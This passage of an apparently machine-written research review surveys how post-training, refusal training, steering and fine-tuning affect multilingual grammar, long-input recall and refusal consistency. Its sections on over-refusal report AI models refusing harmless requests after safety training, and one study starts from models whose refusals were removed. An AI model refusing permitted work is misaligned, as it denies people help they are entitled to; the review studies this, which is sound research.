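| Method | What the model sees | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One sentence at a time | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| English prompt | An English line naming the language, then the sentence | 83.6% | 80.1% |
| Native prompt | The same line in the language of the test | 84.0% | 80.6% |
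| Question | Both sentences, with a request to pick the grammatical one | 70.1% | 69.6% |

The first three methods compare probabilities and show a loss of about 3.5 points. The fourth asks the model to pick the right sentence, so it also depends on whether the model can follow the instruction. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B picked the right sentence only 57% of the time, but gave it the higher probability 79% of the time. The results below all use the direct method.

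Chen and Jumelet also sorted the languages into four tiers by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Seven languages, including English, Russian and Polish, have more than 100 billion tokens. Another 38, including Hebrew and Turkish, have between 1 and 100 billion, and 20, including Welsh, have between 10 million and 1 billion. The remaining 36, including Wolof and dead languages such as Gothic, have less. The tiers are only a rough guide to what the models were trained on, because their developers have not released the training data.

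### Measuring the loss against chance

Post-training lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B from 99.2% to 96.2% in English and from 92.2% to 84.3% in Hebrew. The losses of 3.0 and 7.9 points understate the difference between the two languages, because Hebrew started closer to the 50% that guessing would score.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses the rest. Its accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)/2, or 0.5 + k/2, which makes k twice the accuracy above 50%. The share of this knowledge that disappears is the normalised loss:

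(k_base − k_post) / k_base = (A_base − A_post) / (A_base − 0.5).

For English this is 3.0/49.2, or about 6%. For Hebrew it is 7.9/42.2, or about 19%, three times as much.

Gemma 3 27B had normalised losses of 7.1%, 9.3%, 16.1% and 20.6% across the four tiers, ordered from most to least text. The last two figures are too uncertain to rank, since many languages in the bottom tier have few test pairs. Chen and Jumelet leave out languages in which the base model did no better than guessing, where the formula makes no sense.

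### Differences between families and sizes

The average normalised loss ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for many languages, to 30.9% for Gemma 4 31B. The models with the smallest losses rank differently when the loss is measured in plain percentage points.

| Largest model in the family | Most text | Second tier | Third tier | Least text | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
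| Gemma 4 31B | 7.07 | 10.81 | 11.27 | 7.53 | 9.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.45 | 4.28 | 5.40 | 5.02 | 4.71 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 2.38 | 2.30 | 3.05 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| TinyAya | 4.40 | 2.90 | 2.95 | 0.26 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.80 | 2.03 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.69 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.94 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 1.02 |

TinyAya lost twice as many points as Qwen 3.5, and in the seven languages with the most text it lost more than any model except Gemma 4. Its average normalised loss is only 1.4%, largely because of Bhojpuri. In that language, the base model got 18 of 34 pairs right, one more than half, and the post-trained model got 24. Dividing the gain of six pairs by the base model's margin of one gives a normalised loss of −600%. The average covers a little over 90 languages, and without Bhojpuri it would be about 8%.

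Within Gemma 3, larger models lost less. From the 1-billion to the 27-billion-parameter version, the normalised loss fell from 23.4% to 7.1% in the top tier, from 36.9% to 16.1% in the third, and from 35.9% to 20.6% in the bottom tier, where a model of intermediate size had an even lower but very uncertain loss. Size did not help in Gemma 4, where the smallest model lost 8.6 points and the largest 9.5. Differences between the families matter more than size alone.

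The changes were also mostly from right to wrong, whereas in compressed models the two directions nearly balance. In Gemma 4 31B, 14.5% of all pairs went from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right. Losses outnumbered gains in the largest model of every family, by between 1.4 and 5 to 1.

For half the pairs that Gemma 4 lost in post-training, the base model had rated the grammatical sentence at least 150 times as likely as the other. Chen and Jumelet's claim that post-training mostly loses the base model's weak preferences therefore doesn't fit Gemma 4 well. Weak preferences don't explain the difference between languages either. Among pairs for which the base model's preference was equally strong, the odds of a loss were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the bottom tier of languages as in the top one.

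### What caused the loss

Chen and Jumelet call the drop a "linguistic alignment tax", but the evidence does not isolate the effect of alignment, or even of training.

Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text but put the same sentences inside the chat format for post-trained models. The drop therefore combines the effects of the changed weights and the chat format. The format can have a large effect, since on Llama 3 8B the chat markers accounted for most of the rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues measured. Separating the two effects would require testing both versions in both formats, and Chen and Jumelet do not report such a test.

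Their own results show that the comparison is sensitive to context. By the direct method, Qwen 3 8B appears to improve with post-training, from 72.2% to 78.2%. With one introductory line in the language of the test, the base model scores 81.9% and the post-trained model 79.8%, so a six-point gain becomes a two-point loss. The same reversal happens with three other Qwen models.

Some evidence suggests that the loss is more than an effect of format. For the six largest models, the average loss hardly changes when an introductory line comes before the sentence. Jumelet and colleagues also tried different chat formats for the Gemma 3 models in their earlier study, and the scores did not improve. The choice of chat format is therefore a poor explanation for Gemma 3's loss, though it could still explain Gemma 4's, which was twice as large. Their study also found a drop of 3.3 points from post-training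 across 42 models, after controlling for size and family.

People use these models in the chat format, so the combined loss matters to them whatever its cause. But the combined loss is a poor guide for a developer who wants to know what the training did to the weights.

The other difficulty is that post-training includes much more than alignment. None of the six families has a fully documented recipe, so nobody can say how much of the loss, if any, comes from safety training. A large loss isn't inevitable, though, because Qwen 3.5 35B had a similar base accuracy to Gemma 4 31B and lost about a ninth as many points.

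Studies that start from one model and vary the training can give better evidence about causes. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares two versions of a model in English and eight Indian languages. Both are trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, but only one is rewarded for following instructions in the Indian languages and for its choice of language. A difference between them can't come from pretraining or earlier fine-tuning.

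*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) examines a single stage, the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on several languages. Correctness fell by about 9% in English and by 14% to 17% in Chinese, Spanish and French. Fine-tuning on English alone lowered English correctness by just as much, so the added languages probably did not cause the English loss. That fits the 220 training runs in *English is Not All You Need*, where adding languages nearly always helped or made no difference.

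### Refusal training in twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested an intervention aimed almost entirely at safety. They collected harmful requests in twelve European languages, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and used direct preference optimization to train models to prefer the refusal. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which another developer had removed the ability to refuse, so that any refusals would come from the new training.

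They tried four mixes of data. The balanced mix had 2,889 examples in each of the twelve languages. The high-resource mix kept only English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The third mix used only English, and the fourth used every language except English. The English mix was a twelfth the size of the balanced one, so comparisons between them reflect the amount of data as well as the language.

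All four mixes reduced the share of test requests that the 70-billion-parameter model answered harmfully, from 68% to between 0.5% and 5%. The English-only mix was the least effective for this model. After it, the model still gave harmful answers to 20% of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after the balanced mix.

Krasnodębska and colleagues checked for side effects with Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU that covers nine of the twelve languages. They also gave the models 50 everyday writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether it did what the task required. In the table, "lower" means the six languages the researchers class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), and "higher" means the other six.

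| Measure | Model and languages | Original | Refusals removed | Balanced | High-resource | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU, % | 8B, higher | 57.3 | 56.6 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Global-MMLU, % | 8B, lower | 47.7 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Global-MMLU, % | 70B, higher | 76.7 | 76.4 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| Global-MMLU, % | 70B, lower | 69.0 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
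| Fluency | 8B, higher | 3.51 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 3.52 |
| Fluency | 8B, lower | 2.50 | 2.04 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 2.45 | 1.09 |
| Fluency | 70B, higher | 4.47 | 4.36 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 4.65 | 4.91 |
| Fluency | 70B, lower | 3.79 | 4.01 | 4.11 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.49 |
| Correctness | 8B, higher | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.32 | 3.95 | 3.52 |
| Correctness | 8B, lower | 2.67 | 2.05 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
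| Correctness | 70B, higher | 4.60 | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.95 | 4.72 | 4.17 |
| Correctness | 70B, lower | 4.01 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.48 | 3.71 |

(For the 70B model's fluency in the lower group, the paper prints averages of 4.46 for the balanced mix and 3.93 for no English. The scores for the six languages average 4.11 and 3.49.)

Refusal training did almost no harm if judged by Global-MMLU alone. No language's score fell more than about 0.75 points below the starting model's with any mix. The earlier removal of refusals had lowered the smaller model's score by more than that.

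Results on the writing tasks were much worse. In the lower-resource languages, the balanced mix cut the larger model's correctness from 4.15 to 3.31. Correctness in Lithuanian fell from 4.04 to 2.76, while the Global-MMLU score fell only from 61.3% to 60.6%. Latvian correctness fell even further, to 2.58. Every mix lowered correctness in the lower-resource languages, by between 0.4 and 0.8 points. The losses were smaller in the higher-resource languages, where English-only training slightly raised the score.

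The larger model's replies mostly became more fluent as they became less correct. This may be because the model learned to decline harmless tasks in good Latvian, since every preferred answer in the training data is a refusal. Counting the refusals among the replies would show whether this happened, but Krasnodębska and colleagues do not report a count or any other measure of over-refusal.

The figures for the smaller model are less reliable. In the lower-resource languages, the starting model has the same six scores for fluency as for correctness, which looks like a copying error. The original model's scores don't have this problem, and every mix still lowered correctness by about a point or more compared with them. Some of the averages, such as 4.67, are also impossible with 50 whole-number ratings, so the number of tasks may have varied. The larger model's correctness scores before training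 and after the balanced mix are all possible with 50 ratings, which makes that comparison the most trustworthy.

The smaller model also replied in the wrong language more often after refusal training. Before the training, 84% of its replies to harmful requests in the lower-resource languages were in the language of the request. This share fell to 47% after English-only training and to about 70% after training on the other mixes. Replies to French requests fell from 98% in French to 22% after balanced training, even though the balanced data included French. The larger model almost always replied in the right language.

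"Low-resource" is relative here. Chen and Jumelet put Polish in their top resource tier and the other five languages in their second, so this study provides no evidence about languages with fewer resources, such as Wolof or Welsh.

### Checks that found little or no harm

Several other teams report that multilingual safety alignment left general ability intact. *MPO* (2025) found that it held up in English and, on average, across Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes a small share of a model's weights without further training and reports that scores on translated versions of MMLU and school mathematics largely held. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models kept their knowledge and reasoning ability.

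These findings of no harm are real and agree with the Global-MMLU results for refusal training. They are weaker evidence about how well a model writes, because neither translated MMLU nor Belebele, the reading test in SEDATE's suite, measures writing. In Lithuanian, Global-MMLU scores barely changed while the quality of written replies collapsed. Averages over several languages can also hide a loss in one of them.

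Even a large multilingual project may check capability mainly in English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built safety training data in 44 languages and fine-tuned four small models on it, together with general instruction data. Their main results cover two English capability benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.0% to 65.2% on MMLU and from 84.0% to 67.9% on GSM8K, and a further round of preference training recovered almost none of the loss. Neuwinger et al. call the overall loss "small" and suspect that the general instruction data was partly responsible. Losses this large in English are a good reason to test the other languages too.

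One test of over-refusal across languages used harmless requests that differed from harmful ones only in a few key phrases. After fine-tuning, Olmo 3 7B refused 28% of them, up from 3%, and preference training lowered this only to 20%. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 14% after fine-tuning, then fell to 5% after preference training. The true rates may be lower, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

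## Long inputs after steering and fine-tuning

The multilingual tests still use short questions. Long inputs require a different ability, the ability to find and use a few relevant words among tens of thousands. Two studies from 2026 found losses of this ability that appear only when the input is long enough.

### What long-input tests measure

The simplest long-input test is the needle in a haystack. A program hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and puts a question about it at the end. For example, a sentence among essays about start-ups might give the magic number for "umbrella" as 4817302, and the question would ask for that number. Because the number is random, the model can't have learned it in training and has to find it in the text.

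*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests 17 models on 13 tasks, with inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens long. In some tasks, the model must find a fact hidden in the text (a "needle") among decoys, or list several hidden numbers in full. In others, it must trace a chain of variables, pick out the most frequent words, or answer a question from one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant ones. Most of the models found a single needle without decoys almost every time, but did much worse on the full set of tasks as the input grew. Their developers claimed that all 17 could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half did as well at that length as Llama 2 7B, an older open model, does at 4,000.

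A good score on short inputs is weak evidence of a good score on long ones. In *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on progressively longer texts and ran RULER after each stage. These are its scores after two of the stages.

| Longest training texts, in tokens | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
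| 262,144 | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 87.6 |

The earlier version scores slightly higher at 4,000 tokens but 50 points lower at 128,000. Most MMLU questions and GSM8K problems are far shorter than 4,000 tokens, so they would be no better than the 4,000-token test at revealing this gap.

One reason to leave out long-input tests is the compute they require. According to *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025), one full RULER run at 32,000 tokens takes about nine GPU-hours.

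### How a steering vector moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, offer an explanation of why activation steering can make a model overlook what is in its input. A model reads its input through many small units called attention heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector k_j for each token j it has read so far. The score for token j is

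s_j = q·k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to exp(s_j), and draws most of its information from the tokens with the largest weights.

Luo and colleagues study a form of steering that adds a vector r, multiplied by a strength λ, to every query. The score for token j becomes

s_j + λ·(r·k_j) / √d.

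Adding the same term for every token would leave the attention weights unchanged, but the term depends on each token's key. Tokens whose keys line up with r gain attention and others lose it, whether or not they matter for the question. On inputs of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and stronger steering moved more of it. When Luo and colleagues steered a model towards seeking power and gave it school mathematics problems, it sometimes responded that a price was missing even though the problem stated it.

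A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why steering could do more harm on long inputs. Suppose the needle is a single token whose attention score is 12 higher than every other token's. It gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens and 91% among 16,000. If steering cuts its lead to 9, those shares fall to 89% and 34%. The drop is larger in the longer input because the small amounts of attention on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

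Luo and colleagues' correction, SKOP, uses a set of ordinary tasks to find the directions in which the keys of tokens that get most of the attention differ most from the keys of the rest. It then removes those directions from the steering vector r in the 20% of heads most at risk. A stricter version, designed to prevent all changes in attention, protected the model's abilities but also removed most of the steering effect.

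### Retrieval with and without the correction

For the long-input test, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to wrap its whole reply in double quotation marks and asked it to find a single needle. They compared SKOP with two existing methods. One adds the vector to the queries, as above. The other adds it to the input from which each head computes its queries, keys and values (the content the head passes on). All figures are percentages.

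| Measure | Steering | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle found | None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Needle found | Queries | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Needle found | Attention input | 98.3 | 91.2 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 55.7 |
| Needle found | SKOP | 99.8 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks used | Queries | 88.5 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
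| Quotation marks used | Attention input | 89.6 | 83.2 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| Quotation marks used | SKOP | 84.6 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

Steering looks almost harmless at 1,000 tokens, but the two existing methods lower retrieval by 11 and 20 points at 4,000 tokens, and by 25 and 42 points at 16,000. The steering also weakens, so a user with a long document gets less of the intended behaviour as well as worse retrieval. SKOP recovers about 60% of the retrieval that query steering loses at the two longest lengths, but at 16,000 tokens it still misses about ten more needles in a hundred than the unsteered model.

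The test steered formatting, which is not a safety behaviour. The damage depends on the vector and its strength, so a vector for honesty or refusal could do more or less harm. The test also covers only one model and the easiest kind of needle. It leaves out the most common form of steering, which adds the vector to a layer's activations as a whole and so changes queries, keys and values together. Luo and colleagues leave the analysis of that form to future work. They measured attention directly only on short inputs. Their evidence that lost attention explains the failures at 16,000 tokens is indirect, because it rests on the finding that a correction designed to protect attention also protects retrieval.

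Other researchers have tested steering over long outputs, with mixed results. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell over 20 turns of conversation, from 36% to 10% with a standard steering vector and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own method. *VERS* (2026) reports that steering against expressions of doubt worked just as well in the 50th paragraph of an answer as at the start, without making the text more repetitive. *VERS* adds its vector only at paragraph breaks, which may disrupt the model less than adding it at every token. Neither result shows whether a steered model can still find a clause in a long contract. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists long-context generation and multi-turn steering as untested.

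### Recall after training on reasoning traces

Fine-tuning can also damage long-range recall, at least in one type of model. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation. Hybrid models use standard attention in only a few layers. Their other layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four hybrids on mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. The models were HypeNet with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and Jet-Nemotron-2B. The researchers also trained the two larger HypeNets on OpenThoughts-3, a second set of reasoning traces, and on Tulu-3, a set of ordinary instruction data.

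The table shows how often HypeNet-9B found a number hidden in essays, in percent.

| Input length | Before fine-tuning | Mathematics traces | OpenThoughts-3 traces | Tulu-3 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 64.2 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 86.4 |
| 64K | 95.8 | 64.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| 128K | 72.4 | 17.4 | 41.8 | 88.2 |
| 256K | 67.2 | 9.4 | 22.4 | 78.4 |

The mathematics traces raised the model's average GSM8K accuracy from 15% to 62%, so a capability check that relied on GSM8K would have shown a large gain. Ordinary instruction tuning improved recall at every length, though on HypeNet-5B recall of the same kind of needle at 256,000 tokens barely changed (93.4% before and 93.6% after).

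The odd score in the first row calls for some caution, because the model missed a third of the needles at 32,000 tokens but found 96% at 64,000. Too short a memory should not produce that pattern. Some of the model's early errors probably have another cause, such as badly formed answers, and part of the gain from instruction tuning may be better answering. Format could also lower the score of a model trained on reasoning, because RULER normally supplies the start of the answer for the model to complete, and *LoongRL* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to reason first. But after training on the mathematics traces, HypeNet-9B still scored 100% at 256,000 tokens on an easier version of the test, so format is unlikely to explain the collapse.

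The drop varied widely between models. On the same needle task, HypeNet-5B fell from 93.4% to 83.6% at 256,000 tokens after fine-tuning on the mathematics traces, while Jet-Nemotron-2B fell from 95.6% to 57.8% at 32,000. Model size does not explain the pattern, because HypeNet-5B did better than both the smaller and larger HypeNet models.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to the local structure of reasoning traces, in which each step mostly depends on the one just before it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the training signal on the attention score between two tokens shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between them:

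g(τ) ≤ C·exp(−τ/W),

where g(τ) is the average strength of the signal at distance τ, and C and W are constants. Training therefore adjusts the weights that produce queries and keys mainly to suit nearby tokens. In a hybrid, a few standard attention layers do most of the long-range recall, so there is little to compensate when they drift.

If this account is right, restoring the old query and key weights in those layers should bring recall back. In HypeNet-2B, recall at 128,000 tokens had fallen from 88.0% to 48.4%, and restoring those weights raised it to 83.2% without lowering the GSM8K score. Restoring the value weights instead made recall worse. In HypeNet-9B, restoring the query and key weights raised recall at 256,000 tokens only from 9.4% to 19.6%, less than a fifth of what the model had lost. In Jet-Nemotron-2B at the same length, it lowered recall further. Drift in queries and keys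 is therefore a good explanation for only part of the damage.

The theory alone also doesn't explain why Tulu-3 was harmless, because the same bound applies to any training text, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that reasoning traces create a larger gap between how far back the text repeats itself and how far the training signal reaches. They measured this gap on HypeNet-2B, but compared reasoning traces with general prose rather than with Tulu-3.

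### Preference training on short samples

Ordinary models that have already had thorough long-input training are less of a concern. Yang and colleagues gave three Qwen models preference training on samples of at most 8,192 tokens, then tested them on LongBench-Chat, which consists of conversations about long inputs.

| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
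| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

All three improved, so training on short samples does not have to harm long-input conversation. But preference training aims to produce replies that people like, so a judged conversation score can rise even if the model misses slightly more details. Running RULER before and after the same stage would separate the two effects.

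Instruction tuning also seems to do little harm to ordinary models' performance on long inputs. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites earlier work in which tuning on short instructions preserved this performance. In *Shuffle the Context* (2026), Qwen3-4B gained an advantage from a special form of long-input training and kept it at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens after a round of Tulu-3 tuning.

### Safety training and unlearning

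Only one paper seems to provide direct evidence on safety fine-tuning. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained six open models to respond safely to long inputs that contained harmful material or came with a harmful question. They tested the models before and after training on LongBench and LongBench v2, two sets of more realistic long-input tasks. Eleven of the twelve scores rose. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B's score on LongBench v2, which fell from 30.4% to 28.8%. That is a difference of about eight questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

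This is a good result for Huang and colleagues' method, but a weak test of ordinary safety training, which mostly uses short requests. Their training inputs averaged about 41,000 tokens before they capped the length at 32,000, so the models were trained on long texts as well as on safety. They also tried two common sets of short safety data on two models and found no clear loss on long inputs, but in each case half the training data consisted of general long-input tasks. They did not report a run with short safety data alone, which would show whether such data harms performance on long inputs.

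Nobody seems to have published RULER or LongBench scores for a model before and after either refusal training alone or unlearning. The closest result for unlearning uses short inputs. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) made models forget facts about invented authors, then supplied those facts in the prompt and asked about them. After RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on the forgotten material, a judge gave Gemma 2B's answers an average of 0.00 out of 1 and Qwen3-8B's 0.05. The models' scores on other material stayed around 0.6. When Peng and colleagues added training to answer as before if the prompt contains the fact, the scores on the forgotten facts rose to 0.99 and 0.97. They leave long documents and larger models to future work.

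RULER in its usual form would also miss a likely side effect of refusal training, that models learn to decline questions about long documents. Hsieh and colleagues supply the start of each answer, partly to stop models from refusing, so a model with this problem could still score well. Input length can affect refusals even without new training. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the inputs of AI agents to up to 200,000 tokens and found that some models refused more often and others less. A long-input test of refusal training would therefore need to count both refusals and correct answers at several lengths.

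## Consistency of refusals

A count of refusals can conflate whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it answers harmless requests that resemble them, and whether it makes the same decision each time it gets the same request.

A test that contains only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on SorryBench. XSTest includes both kinds of request, with 250 harmless prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful ones with similar wording. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal turned down 76.0% of the harmful prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. Its overall refusal rate was 39%, but a model that refused 39% of each kind would have the same rate, so the overall rate doesn't show whether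 a model can tell the two kinds apart.

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a nurse who gets an answer on Monday may get a refusal to the same request on Tuesday. Researchers therefore have to repeat requests to test whether a model refuses consistently. A model can also refuse at first and then comply later in a conversation or task, as *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found with some agents.

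### Repeating 876 harmful requests

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request under 20 settings, one for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. The seed fixes the random choices. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

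Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of replies that have the most common label:

S = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N.

One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. An index of 1 means all the replies had the same label, whether refusal or compliance. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

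The table shows the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once. Each temperature column covers five replies per request, so the label has fewer chances to change than in the column for all 20.

| Model | All 20 settings | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
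| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 |

Between 18% and 28% of requests changed label, depending on the model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average share from 7.8% to 19.4%. Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average across all 20 settings from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen found that 89% of the 112 requests about copyright were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

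Some of the label changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, but the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets of replies, so at least 9 of the model's 81 label changes at that temperature were judge noise. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, noise alone would change about 51 labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 identical sets, so judge noise explains very little of that model's instability.

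A reliable check needs more replies at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen measured how often a smaller set of replies gave the same majority label as the full set. At temperature 0, one reply gave 98.7% agreement. Three replies gave 97.4% at temperature 0.3 but only 94.8% at temperature 1, where Larsen recommends using more. With all four temperatures pooled, agreement was 92.5% for one reply and 97.8% for ten.

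These numbers are for finding a model's usual decision, and finding rare exceptions takes more replies. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, five independent replies will all be refusals 59% of the time. It takes 29 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once.

Larsen's study covers only finished models, so it doesn't show that an intervention made them inconsistent. Showing this would require running the same test on the models before their safety training. The study also used only harmful requests, so it provides no evidence about how consistently the models answer harmless ones.

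### Over-refusal before and after safety training

The before-and-after evidence on over-refusal is much better. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model refused, and the percentage of StrongREJECT's harmful requests, some of them disguised, for which it gave a harmful answer. Lower is better on both.

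| Model | Requests | Before | Ordinary | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless, refused | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful, answered | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmless, refused | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful, answered | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Harmless, refused | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
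| Qwen3 8B | Harmful, answered | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worst on both measures in all three models, so refusing more harmless prompts doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Gemma trained with reasoning refused almost no harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 38.6% of a separate set of jailbreaks, compared with 3.4% after ORPO.

Two details weaken the comparison between methods. Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of examples for ORPO, and they counted refusals on XSTest by searching for stock phrases. That search could miss refusals that a model reaches through reasoning and phrases in its own words.

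Over-refusal also varies with the random seed used in training. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 points between two training runs of Qwen3-8B that used the same recipe but different seeds. Qwen3's rise from 17.2% to 24.0% could therefore be chance, but Llama's rise from 6.0% to 59.6% is far too large for that. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), over-refusal in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 1.6% to 41.2% after one kind of safety training and to 36.4% after another. The multilingual safety training described earlier also made some models refuse more harmless requests.

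### Safety training with less over-refusal

One explanation is that models learn to refuse in response to harmless features of the harmful requests in their training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) calls these features refusal triggers. For example, the word "kill" could become a trigger, and the model might then refuse a request to kill a computer program.

The wording of the training replies also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the replies to the safety examples. A typical reply starts with a stock refusal and then explains why the request is harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that each version answered.

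| Safety replies in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44 | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Varied refusals and reason | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Dropping the stock refusal greatly reduced over-refusal, with at most a small rise in harmful answers. A polite but equally repetitive opening did nearly as badly as the refusal, which suggests that the repetition itself causes much of the problem. Kim and Kim call the differences in general ability negligible, but the version trained only on reasons scored 46.5% on MMLU, against 52.3% for the version trained on both refusals and reasons. The same change raised Mistral 7B's score by four points, so variation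 between training runs is a plausible explanation for the drop.

Another approach adds a training stage before safety training. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used this stage to train models to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes differently in their activations. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model answered from 59% to 85%, while safety fell from 93% to 91%. The method also appears to have had other side effects. MMLU fell by only two points, but OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and ARC-Challenge fell from 56% to 51%.

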